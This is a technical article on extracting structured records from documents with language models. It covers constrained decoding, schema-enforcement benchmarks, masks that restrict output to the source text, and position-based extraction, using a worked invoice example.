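| services | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The model assigns "services" 12 times the probability of "hull materials", but masked greedy decoding still writes "hull materials". The mask permits the first token of either value, and greedy decoding picks "hull" because it is the more probable first token. The mask then allows only "materials" to follow. Without the mask, greedy decoding would have written "hull inspection", which a simple check against the list would catch. The same check would miss "hull materials", because that value is on the list even though it is wrong here.

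This happens, *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, because the mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output but doesn't account for how probable that output is. Sampling has the same problem. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a grammar of five-digit strings of 0s and 1s in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with 0s, so only 17 strings are valid. If the model assigns equal probability to all strings, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, half of the samples start with 0 and must become 00000, so that string gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/32.

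Park and colleagues proposed a repair in 2024, which they called grammar-aligned decoding. It weights each token by the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction:

corrected p(v) = p(v) × h(text so far + v) / h(text so far)

Here h is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid output. In the example, h is 0.05 after "hull", 0.9 after "serv" and 0.39 at the start (0.03 + 0.36, ignoring "travel"). The corrected probability of "hull" is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.39, or about 8%, and that of "serv" is about 92%, so greedy decoding would now write "services".

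Computing h is hard because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid completions, and a record with free-text fields has far too many. Park and colleagues approximate h by repeatedly sampling outputs and subtracting the probability of each invalid one they find. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), this works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but it becomes slow when there are many different errors. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of the complete output.

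Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's own relative probabilities among the valid outputs, so it would not correct the supplier's name if the model gives "Halden Marine AS" the highest probability.

A cruder distortion comes from how models split text into tokens. A model may normally write a space and a quotation mark as a single token. If the software accepts only tokens that match one element of the grammar, the model can't use that combined token and has to write the same JSON with an unusual sequence of tokens, which can affect everything that follows. Two systems that enforce the same schema can therefore give different values. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which a model describes an imaginary person, and the person's age changes from 32 to 35 under this kind of restriction. On school maths problems in JSON, the restriction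 reduced the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 41.5% to 30.8%, while a version that allowed the combined tokens scored 41.8%.

### Valid records with wrong values

Several benchmarks now score the format and the values separately. The largest discussed here is *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 5,324 records. The sources were Wikipedia passages, PDFs converted to text with OCR, and meeting transcripts. All models received text, so the scores do not depend on how well they read images or understand speech.

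The benchmark's main score, value accuracy, is field accuracy with exact matching. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each type of source.

| Source | Records | Average length in tokens | Best model | Records that fit the schema | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | 919 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| PDF documents | 209 | 527 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
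| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 7,373 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

Across all sources, value accuracy was about 15 to 25 percentage points below the share of records that matched the schema. GPT-5.4 returned a valid record for 99.97% of the Wikipedia questions, but only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct.

Most models achieved this high compliance without a mask. In the main test, Singh and colleagues only put the schema in the prompt, but they also asked the providers to enforce it for three models on the meeting transcripts. With enforcement, value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19.0% to 21.2% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and fell from 18.0% to 17.3% for GPT-5.4. The gains may come largely from better compliance with the schema, because a record that breaks it scores zero on all its values, and the share of valid records rose by almost 10 points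 for the two Gemini models.

For GPT-5.4, the share of valid records fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, which should not happen if enforcement works as described. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it may have happened because some records reached the limit of 2,048 output tokens.

The low scores also make wrong values seem more common than they are. "United States" is marked wrong if the reference is "American", as are "First of December" for "December 1st" and the right items in a different order. This strictness matters most for the meetings, where a question may ask for the main decisions and a model could reasonably word the answer differently from the reference. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words, the best score on the transcripts was 46.4%.

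Some errors did depart from the source, including two in outputs that fit their schemas. One model extracted a product's target age group as "25 to 35" when the meeting had settled on 15 to 35. Another wrote "American country music artist" where the passage had only "country music artist".

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, compared prompting and enforcement more directly. They gave 22 open models 995 messages such as support requests and sick notes, each written to contain all the requested information. In one set-up, the prompt included the schema and an example. In the other, the software also enforced the schema. These are the totals for all models:

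| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed records | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failed records, which a program cannot read, but the number of correct records fell slightly. Some of the additional wrong values were probably there all along but went uncounted because they were in unreadable records. This doesn't account for all of them, because the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rarely failed in either set-up, yet its number of entirely correct records fell from 433 to 364.

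The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model shows most clearly how the errors change. With the prompt alone, 36.8% of its faulty records lacked a field and 76.7% had a wrong value. With enforcement, none lacked a field and 99.7% had a wrong value. The number of faulty records fell from 790 to 605 for this model, but rose by 2% to 13% for all the larger versions. A program can easily detect a missing field, but finding a wrong value requires checking it against the message.

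Enforcement doesn't seem to help much with plain copying either. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (ICML 2026), Hoang gave a travel assistant structured lists of flights that it only had to present to the user. The model preserved 87% to 89% of the fields on average, whether it wrote a formatted table, a block of JSON or output with the provider's schema enforcement. Typical errors were wrong times, shortened names and missing rows.

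The formats differed only for the longest lists, where schema enforcement still produced a result but took 1.5 times as long. Hoang's solution was to send the flight data straight to the user's screen, so the model can't alter any values. This works only when the data is already structured, whereas with an invoice, some system has to find the values first.

### The dispute over whether format constraints reduce accuracy

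Some researchers argue that enforcing a format makes answers worse. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with several kinds of structured output. Models generally scored lower on reasoning tasks when the format was stricter. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, they often did as well or better in JSON.

The order of the fields was one cause of the lower accuracy in JSON. In a task that required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON response, so it had to answer before working anything out. GPT-4o mini, using a newer feature that enforced a full schema, came much closer to its free-text results. On school maths it scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% in free text, and on the last-letter task it did slightly better with the schema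 than in free text.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison was unfair. Kurt works at .txt, which develops software for structured output, and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is easy to check. One prompt for the JSON condition told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or explaining what the tool was. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforcement than without it on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. Kurt's schema for the last-letter task also limited the answer to four capital letters, so some of the gain on that task may come from ruling out impossible answers.

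*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, asking for a structured format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. If that is typical, even perfect grammar-aligned decoding would recover only a small part of the loss. Three of the four closed models tested lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

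A later study goes further in defence of masking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that enforcement matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and the expected format were the same. They also prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the answer is valid and any earlier reasoning stays the same:

p(right answer with mask) = p(right answer without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_m)

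Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step in generating the right answer. No Z can be greater than 1, so dividing the answer's probability by them never lowers it.

This result is consistent with the "hull materials" example. With sampling, the mask raises the probability of "services" from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires, but it also raises the probability of "hull materials" from 3% to 60%. Without the mask, the other 61% of outputs are invalid. In the proof, an invalid answer counts as no better than a valid wrong one, which is reasonable for a benchmark score. For an accounts department, however, an invalid category that stops the process may be much less harmful than a wrong one that goes through.

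Enforcement lowered accuracy in some recent tests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, and that enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The 25-point loss is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Differences in how the software handles tokens could explain some of it, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured a loss of almost 11 points with a crude mask, but this is a guess.

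The effect of enforcing a format also seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku scored 52.5% with JSON and 80.7% with an equally detailed prompt in prose. The more capable Opus 4.7 also lost about 5 points on competition maths. The paper concludes that formatting competes with reasoning when a task is near the limit of what a model can do.

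### Reasoning first, then filling in the record

The two sides largely agree on the remedy of letting the model reason in free text and enforcing the format only for the final answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) start applying the mask when the model writes a trigger token, such as an opening bracket. This adds only 10 to 20 tokens. On most tasks it did better than Tam and colleagues' approach, in which a second model converts the finished answer into the required format.

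Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models*, show that letting a model reason before answering in a constrained format can greatly improve its accuracy. On school maths problems, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 84.9% in free text, 16.1% when the mask forced it to answer immediately, and 87.7% when it reasoned freely before a constrained answer. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, all three scores were between 77% and 78%.

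Most extraction is probably closer to the multiple-choice questions. Copying an invoice number requires no calculation, so a mask has little reasoning to interrupt. Working out the payment period from two dates does require calculation, and a model might do better if it could write that out first. A schema can allow this if it puts a field for the calculation before the field for the result.

Enforcement has had modest effects in direct tests on extraction. *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, reports that it slightly improved the results of most models. One vision model did slightly worse, scoring 0.69 instead of 0.71 on a measure of similarity to the reference. But none of the compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers produced valid JSON without enforcement.

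Large schemas may be an exception. Ferguson and colleagues found that accuracy could fall even when a provider accepted the schema and the model returned a valid record. They suggest that a model given only a prompt can skip a difficult section and still get the rest right, but a mask makes it write something for every part of the schema.

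## Decoding restricted to the document's own words

A schema allows "Halden Marine AS" because it contains nothing about the invoice. Decoding software can also build its mask from the document. While the model is writing a value, the software permits only tokens that continue some stretch of the document, plus the closing quotation mark. "Marine" does not appear on the invoice, so the model cannot write it.

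### A graph of every substring

At each step, the software must determine which tokens can come next. A suffix automaton represents every substring of the document in a compact graph. Each arrow is labeled with one character, and a string occurs in the document exactly when a path of arrows from the start state spells it. Storing each substring separately would take too much space, since a contract of 100,000 characters has about five billion pairs of start and end points.

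The graph stays small because substrings that end at the same places share a state. In the line "Halden Marin AS", the strings "en", "den", "lden", "alden" and "Halden" all end at the sixth character and nowhere else, so they share state 6. The string "n" ends at both the sixth and the twelfth character, so it has a state of its own. This is the whole automaton for the line, with an underscore for each space:

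```
Main path:  0 -H-> 1 -a-> 2 -l-> 3 -d-> 4 -e-> 5 -n-> 6 -_-> 7 -M-> 8
            8 -a-> 9 -r-> 10 -i-> 11 -n-> 12 -_-> 13 -A-> 14 -S-> 15

Also from 0:        a -> X    l -> 3    d -> 4    e -> 5    n -> Y    _ -> Z
                    M -> 8    r -> 10   i -> 11   A -> 14   S -> 15

X ("a"):            l -> 3    r -> 10
Y ("n"):            _ -> Z
Z ("_" or "n_"):    M -> 8    A -> 14
```

Following M, a, r, i and n from state 0 leads to state 12. The only arrow out of state 12 is labeled with a space, so the model can continue to "AS" or end the value, but it cannot add an "e".

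The line has 15 characters and 116 different substrings, but the graph needs only 19 states and 31 arrows. A text of n characters needs at most 2n − 1 states, according to dsa-templates' library documentation, *Crate suffix_automaton*, so the 100,000-character contract needs at most 199,999. A program builds the graph in one pass through the text, and looking up a string takes time proportional to the string's length, however long the document is.

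Suppose the model writes the supplier's name as the tokens "Hal", "den", " Mar", "in" and " AS". The choice of next token narrows quickly:

| Written so far | Rest of the line | Strings the next token could be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole line | Any of the 116 substrings |
| Halden Marin AS, up to "Hal" | "den Marin AS" | 12 ("d", "de", "den" and so on) |
| Up to "Halden" | " Marin AS" | 9 |
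| Up to "Halden Mar" | "in AS" | 5 ("i", "in", "in ", "in A", "in AS") |
| Up to "Halden Marin" | " AS" | 3 |
| The full name | Nothing | None, so the value must close |

A real vocabulary contains only some of these strings. The token "ine" is not among the five that can follow "Halden Mar", so the software removes it, however high its logit is. In the earlier example, where "ine" had a logit of 5 and "in" had 4.5, greedy decoding would now write the right name.

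In practice, the graph covers the whole document, which leaves more choices open. After "NOK ", the model can write either "1" or "2", because the invoice has two amounts.

Developers can use existing libraries for this. Formatron, a library for controlling the format of model output, has a substring extractor built on a suffix automaton. It supplies the extractor as a grammar rule for kbnf, a decoding engine that works with any model's vocabulary. LLGuidance also has a substring module. A developer can therefore combine a schema for the record with a substring rule for chosen fields.

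### Tokens that straddle a boundary

The graph works with characters, but the model writes tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, give the example of "Hello.", which may enter the prompt as "Hello" and a full stop. The model may start its copy with "Hel" instead. If the software permits only the prompt's own tokens, it blocks the "lo" that should follow. It has to permit every token whose text matches the beginning of the document text that comes next.

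Quotation marks cause a similar problem in JSON. One token may contain the opening quotation mark and the first letters of the value, and another may contain the last letters, the closing mark, a comma and a line break. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that rejecting such tokens can lower accuracy. Semin and colleagues propose a method, LogitMatch, that checks only the part of the token that falls inside the value.

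Some tokens do not contain a whole character. The Norwegian letter "å" takes two bytes in the usual encoding, and a token can hold only one of them. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, match the text byte by byte and let a value start or end only between complete characters. Matching bytes also helps when a value starts or ends inside a word, where the tokeniser may not have made a split. In one of their datasets, this is true of 22% of the stretches of text to be marked.

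Permitting every possible split also has drawbacks. According to a comment in LLGuidance's code, letting the model choose how to split text that the grammar already fixes generally lowers both quality and speed. Štulc and Drchal compromise by letting a token end inside one of the prompt's tokens but not extend into the next. Developers can easily get such details wrong. *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation* reports many subtle problems of this kind, some in existing libraries.

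### The guarantee, applied to the invoice

If the mask covers a field from the first character to the last, and the model finishes the value, the value is a continuous string in the text the software received. This rules out four of the five errors in the invoice table, because "Halden Marine AS", "PO-48213", "Norway" and the invoice number with two digits swapped are not on the invoice. The digit 7 appears only once on the invoice, so once the model has started the invoice number with it, the only remaining mistake is to stop too early or too late.

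The fifth error, the net amount in the total field, is still possible because 18,400.00 appears in the document. Values can also start or end in the wrong place. "Halden", "Halden Marin" and "Halden Marin AS" plus the next line are all substrings, and so are "4 March 2026" and the made-up purchase-order number 8826 from the discussion of text searches. Requiring values to start and end at word boundaries would exclude the last two but still allow the shortened names.

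If the purchase-order number is absent from the document and its field does not allow null, the mask prevents the model from writing "PO-48213", but the model still has to write something. It may enter the invoice number, which would pass a later search of the document. Formatron has a setting that permits an empty value, but it is off by default. If the country is absent, a model that would otherwise write "Norway" might begin with the single letter "N". The only continuation on the invoice is "OK", so the country becomes "NOK". The same distortion produced "hull materials" from the list of expense categories.

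The mask also blocks correct values that the document writes differently. The customer wants the date as 2026-03-14, but on the invoice a line break follows "2026", so the model can't write the hyphen. It can't write 23000.00 either, because the invoice has a comma after "23". The simplest solution is to extract both values as printed and let an ordinary program convert them. This works for "14 March 2026" but not for a date like 03/04/2026, where the right conversion depends on the country. A payment period of 30 days or the category "services" isn't printed on the invoice, so those fields need a different rule.

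For a scanned document, the guarantee applies to the OCR text. If OCR has read "Slattery" as "Slatters", the mask forces the model to repeat the mistake, even where the model might have corrected it. If the model receives only a picture of the page, the software has no text to build the graph from. The software also needs access to the logits at every step, which is why Semin and colleagues could not apply LogitMatch to GPT-5-mini.

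### Earlier systems that copied from a source

Researchers built copying into language models well before they used masks for it. See, Liu and Manning introduced the pointer-generator network for summarising in 2017. At each step, the network computes ordinary probabilities over its vocabulary and also spreads attention over the words of the source. A learned switch, g, between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

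p(w) = g × p_vocabulary(w) + (1 − g) × total attention on w in the source

Suppose g is 0.4, the vocabulary part gives "Marine" a probability of 0.5 and "Marin" 0.05, and 0.8 of the attention is on "Marin" in the source. The network then gives "Marin" 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.50 and "Marine" 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Copying makes the right name more likely, but the wrong one remains possible. Zhang and colleagues, who made the copying benchmark, note that such networks are designed to improve text in general rather than to produce exact copies.

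*Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) used a strict rule for a different purpose, finding documents. Its system, SEAL, lets a model generate only phrases that occur in a large collection, then retrieves the documents that contain them. Instead of a suffix automaton, it uses an FM-index, which is compressed to save memory. Given a phrase, the index can list every token that follows it in the collection and every document that contains it, as *1-PAGER* (2023) explains. The lookup time depends on the length of the phrase and the size of the vocabulary, not on the size of the collection. SEAL could compete with established search systems even though its language model had only about 400 million parameters.

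The paper suggests that the same index could force generated text to come from a list of trusted sources. For extraction, an index over many documents would weaken the guarantee. If it covered all the customer's invoices, the model could output a purchase-order number from another supplier's invoice.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) came closer to extraction with GopherCite, which answers questions from web pages. The model writes an answer, the title of a document and then a quotation inside special brackets, where the software permits only exact text from that document. Without this constraint, the 280-billion-parameter model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

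Human raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The ratings apply to the whole system, including its search and its training on human preferences, so they do not isolate the effect of exact quotation. The constraint also does not apply to the answer itself, so a record with the same design could give the value "Halden Marine AS" with an exact quotation of "Halden Marin AS".

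### Source masks in extraction tests

*Informed Named Entity Recognition Decoding for Generative Language Models*, an early test on names, trained Llama 7B on eight merged datasets and compared decoding with and without a mask. On news sentences, the mask raised F1 from 86.5% to 90.3%. After further training on the news dataset, the gain shrank to 0.3 points (from 92.4% to 92.8%, both rounded). The researchers ran each experiment once. Their mask also enforced the list of types and the layout of the answer, so the restriction to source words may account for only part of the gain.

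The paper's published rule is weaker than a suffix automaton, although the paper describes its method as eliminating any risk of hallucination. After each token, the rule permits the token that follows it in the source, regardless of earlier tokens. It does not specify what happens when a token occurs twice. On the invoice, "14" follows the colon after "date" in one line, and "13" follows it in another. If the software permits both, the model can write "Invoice date: 13 April 2026", which is not on the invoice.

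LogitMatch gives a cleaner comparison because Semin and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without it. The model lists pieces of text in JSON, and the mask applies only inside the field that holds the text. The mask eliminated pieces that the program could not find in the input. In one example, the input had "Saint - Gaudens". The unmasked model removed the spaces around the hyphen, so an exact search could not find the name, while the masked model kept them.

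Accuracy did not always improve as a result. Semin and colleagues measured it with a character-level F1 that also requires the right label. On marking grammar errors, where the exact wrong wording matters, the score rose from 12.1% to 17.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 15.5% to 23.0% for Mistral Small 24B. On finding names, the score fell from 74.1% to 73.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 81.7% to 79.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. One possible reason is that an unmatched name drops out of the results, whereas a masked model has to complete it with text from the document, which may be the wrong text.

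Štulc and Drchal apply the mask to the whole document. The model copies the text from beginning to end and inserts tags around the parts it selects. At each step, the software permits only the next piece of the source or a valid tag. Štulc and Drchal compared this with asking the model for a JSON list of excerpts, each with some surrounding context to locate it. Across six datasets, 8.5% of the excerpts had a context that did not occur in the input, and on legal passages the figure was 22.4%. Enforcing the JSON format did not lower the overall rate, which was 9.2%, while the mask reduced it to zero. Of 255,312 masked runs, only 56 failed, either because the model ran out of tokens or because it never finished its reasoning.

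The masked method was nevertheless less accurate on average on four of the six datasets and about equal on the other two. The results for one recent model, Qwen3.8-27B with a little reasoning, show how much the difference varies:

| Task | JSON list, no source mask | Tagged copy with source mask |
|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 87.4% | 80.4% |
| Names in 12 languages | 89.4% | 54.4% |
| Answers in legal passages | 33.5% | 51.8% |
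| Grammar errors | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Translation errors | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Toxic wording | 28.4% | 20.0% |

These differences combine the effect of the mask with the effect of tagging a full copy. When Štulc and Drchal kept the tagging prompt and only turned off the mask, scores usually fell, most for models that copied badly. The small gemma-4-E2B scored 56.4% on news with the mask and 11.3% without it, because any change in the copy made the whole answer unusable. But Qwen3.8-27B scored higher without the mask, at 70.6%, on names in 12 languages.

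Most of the remaining errors came from selecting the wrong text. A model that copies the whole text has to decide at every possible place whether to open a tag, and it opened too many. It missed fewer of the right passages than the other methods but selected more wrong ones. Its answers from legal passages averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 in the reference. On English news, 12.8% of its selections had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for the JSON list.

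Copying everything is also slow when a long document has few values. On the legal passages, it took 3.6 times as many tokens as the JSON list when the models did not reason first. The mask added no measurable time. To imitate a long document, Štulc and Drchal joined 64 sentences into one input. On news, gemma-4-E2B's score with the masked copy fell from 56.4% to 8.5%, while the JSON list still reached 50.5%. On the same kind of input in 12 languages, gpt-oss-20b scored 43.2% with the masked copy and 23.5% with the list. The guarantee therefore held on long inputs, but how well the models selected values depended heavily on the model and the task.

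### CopyGen: correcting the scores instead of forbidding tokens

CopyGen, a more flexible approach by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and trains three small networks to determine when to copy, how far to copy and where to stop.

To decide whether to copy at each step, the program finds the longest ending of the output so far that also occurs in the source. If this ending is shorter than five tokens, the model writes the next token in the ordinary way. Otherwise, the first network uses the length of the match and the model's internal state to choose between copying and ordinary writing. The five-token minimum prevents a match on only a common word or a comma from starting a copy.

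**How far to copy.** The second network proposes a number of tokens to take from the source:

proposed length = exp(softplus(f)), rounded down

Here f is the network's output, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. The logarithmic scale helps because copies range from a few tokens to hundreds. A proposal that is too long is acceptable because the next stage trims it. For Qwen3-8B on scientific passages, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median copy that the program kept was 140.

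**Where to stop.** The language model computes logits for the proposed tokens, and the program works out each token's source margin, which is its logit minus that of the strongest rival. The third network then adds a correction:

corrected margin = source margin + 8 × tanh(g)

Here g is the third network's output. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction stays between −8 and 8. The program keeps the proposed tokens before the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less. If the text so far matches several places in the source, it tries each and chooses the one that gives the longest copy. If the program rejects every proposal at the first token, the model writes one token, using logits with the same kind of correction.

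The earlier margins for the supplier's name show why the correction has to vary. The margin was −0.5 for "in", which the model should have copied, and 0.2 for "Invoice", where it should have stopped. The network has to learn to add 1 for "in" and subtract 1 for "Invoice", so the margins become 0.5 and −0.8.

Training concentrates on such close cases. A token that the model should copy gets a weight of 1 / (1 + e^m), where m is its source margin. At a margin of −0.5 the weight is 0.62, and at a margin of 10 it is about 0.00005. For tokens past the end of the passage, the weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

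CopyGen raised the average exact match of the three small models from 51.9% to 70.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tested other ways of using the source during decoding:

| Method | Contract clauses | Scientific passages | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Hard source mask | 0% | 62.5% | 89.4% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Longest match, always copied | 0% | 12.4% | 92.9% | 0% | 26.3% |
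| CopySpan (a trained pointer-generator for whole spans) | 3.3% | 19.5% | 85.0% | 20.4% | 32.1% |
| CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 70.3% |

On average, the hard mask did no better than ordinary decoding. It brought a large gain on code, where it beat CopyGen, but failed completely on contracts. Zhang and colleagues link the failure to the JSON strings that had to contain the clauses. When a clause runs over several lines, JSON writes each line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. The contract doesn't contain that sequence, so a mask that allows only text from the contract probably made the right answer impossible.

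This problem comes from fitting the mask to the output format, and software can avoid it by treating the JSON code for a line break as the line break itself. LogitMatch shows that a source mask can work inside JSON strings. Without the contracts, the hard mask would average 68.8% and ordinary decoding 64.6%. Most invoice fields fit on one line and would not have this problem.

The lack of any gain on passages and keys is harder to dismiss. A mask allows a copy that stops too early or runs too long, which could explain the result for scientific passages. But a strict substring mask should have prevented errors like "Ipv" for "IPv" in a random key. Either the models made other mistakes in the same keys, or this version of the mask let them write text that wasn't in the source.

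CopyGen's advantage comes almost entirely from the learned correction. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 77.0% to 60.5%, almost the same as ordinary decoding at 60.3%. A fixed correction of 1 helped very little, raising Qwen3-8B's average on the three tasks other than random keys from 58.0% to 59.5%, compared with 72.9% for the learned correction.

The comparison with the hard mask is not quite even, because CopyGen's networks were trained on examples of the benchmark's own tasks and the mask needed no training. Ordinary fine-tuning on those examples worked better still, averaging 91.3%. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models raised the average to 95.2%, but more than nine tenths of the increase came from the random keys. Qwen3-4B, which fine-tuning had barely helped on keys, rose from 56.0% to 90.4%. On contracts, two of the three fine-tuned models did not improve, and the third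 gained less than a point.

CopyGen also transfers unevenly to new kinds of document. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the other two realistic tasks and tested Qwen3-8B on contracts, the model scored 16.3%, the same as without CopyGen. On scientific passages, training on other material still raised the score from 77.2% to 85.5%. A user with a new type of contract will therefore probably need training examples.

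Speed is a more dependable benefit, because the program can accept many tokens at once. On the three realistic tasks, CopyGen made Qwen3-8B about three times as fast in vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

CopyGen would change very little for the short fields on an invoice. It cannot start copying until five tokens match the source, whereas a substring mask applies from the first token. "Halden Marin AS" is only five tokens long, so CopyGen would have nothing left to copy. The invoice number has six tokens, so CopyGen could help with the last one at most, after the model had already copied or altered the 882 in the middle.

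## Outputs tied to a place in the document: positions, line numbers and checked quotations

Source masks and CopyGen control the model while it writes, which requires access to its logits. Another way to tie a value to the document is to have the model report where it found the value. Most systems that use this approach process the finished output, so they also work with models offered through an API. The guarantee is strongest when the model gives only a position and ordinary code copies the text found there, because the model then cannot alter the value. When the model writes the value itself and cites a line number or quotation as evidence, the code has to check the value against that evidence.

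### Positions instead of words

Word labelling, the older method described at the start, already works with positions. So do pointer models, which compute two probabilities for every word in the document: that the value starts there, and that it ends there. The program picks the start i and end j with the highest product:

score(i, j) = p_start(i) × p_end(j), where i is not after j

Suppose a pointer model gives "Halden" a probability of 0.9 as the start of the supplier's name, and gives "AS" 0.5 and "Marin" 0.4 as its end. Multiplying the start and end probabilities gives 0.45 for "Halden Marin AS" and 0.36 for "Halden Marin", so the program copies the full name from the invoice. Slightly different probabilities could cut the name short, but the program could never produce "Halden Marine AS" because that text isn't in the invoice.

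Developers still build extractors like this. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a study of question answering for researchers, compares language models that quote passages with smaller models that score the text. The smaller models include Provence, which removes irrelevant sentences, and Zilliz Semantic Highlight, which selects relevant sentences or tokens. The study's benchmark pairs 20 questions with five passages each, and 53 of the 100 passages contain nothing relevant. Anything an extractor selects from those 53 is wrong, even if it copies the words exactly. An invoice extractor also needs a way to select nothing when an invoice has no purchase-order number.

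Labelling needs a lot of training, especially when layouts vary. *LMDX* (Perot, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling models with a Google language model on US registration forms for foreign agents. With ten training documents and unfamiliar layouts in the test, the best labelling model had an F1 of 54.2%, while the language model, which had already trained on other kinds of forms, had 86.9%. With 200 training documents, the scores were 77.3% and 90.2%. But on shop receipts, with 800 training documents, the best labelling model scored 95.7% and the best language model 95.6%. Someone processing many similar documents may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a labelling model.

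### Asking a language model for character positions

A language model can also write a position as numbers. In the invoice, "Halden Marin AS" runs from character 0 up to character 15, so the model would write "0:15" and a program would look up the name at that position.

Models are bad at giving character positions because they process tokens and have no direct count of the characters. In one test by Semin and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B had to mark a translation error in a Czech sentence. It gave the range 247:261, which starts two letters into one word and ends after the first letter of another. When the prompt put each word's position in front of it, the same model gave 253:266, which covered whole words.

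The table shows character-level F1 scores for Llama 3.3 70B with different kinds of output on two tasks. One was to find names in 13 languages. The other was to find certain occurrences of a pattern in a list of random words, such as those that do not follow the word "house".

| What the model writes | Names | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the text with tags | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| Character positions | 27.7% | 36.6% |
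| Character positions, with numbers added to the prompt | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Quoted text | 81.7% | 48.5% |
| Quoted text and which occurrence it is | 81.6% | 86.5% |

Asking for positions alone gave poor results on both tasks, although a valid position always points to real text. Adding numbers to the prompt improved the scores greatly, but on names they stayed well below those for quoting or tagging. Semin and colleagues suggest that the inserted numbers may make the text harder for the model to interpret.

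Quoting did badly on repeated patterns because a quotation does not identify which of several identical strings it refers to. Asking the model to also specify the occurrence, such as the second "NOK" on the invoice, solved most of this problem. It made almost no difference for names, which seldom repeat within a sentence. An extracted date has the same value wherever it comes from, but its location matters to a reviewer checking whether the words beside it are "Invoice date" or "Due date".

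### Rewriting the document with tags

In inline tagging, which Štulc and Drchal combined with a source mask, the model repeats the whole document and puts tags around the values. The supplier's line would become:

```
<supplier>Halden Marin AS</supplier>
```

A program then finds the tagged text in the original document. This keeps each value in its context, which helps when the same string appears more than once. But without a source mask, the model may change a word inside a tag, and an exact search will fail to find the value.

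Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Span Annotation*, tested inline tagging with eight recent models on five datasets, using 100 documents from each. They tried prompts with only the names of the labels, then added definitions, then three worked examples. A tag counted as correct only if its label, start and end all matched the reference. These are the F1 scores for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average:

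| Text to find | Labels | Label names only | With definitions | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts | 17 | 22.4% | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| Amounts in company filings | 139 | 8.8% | 57.5% | 53.0% |
| Personal data in business records | 55 | 51.5% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
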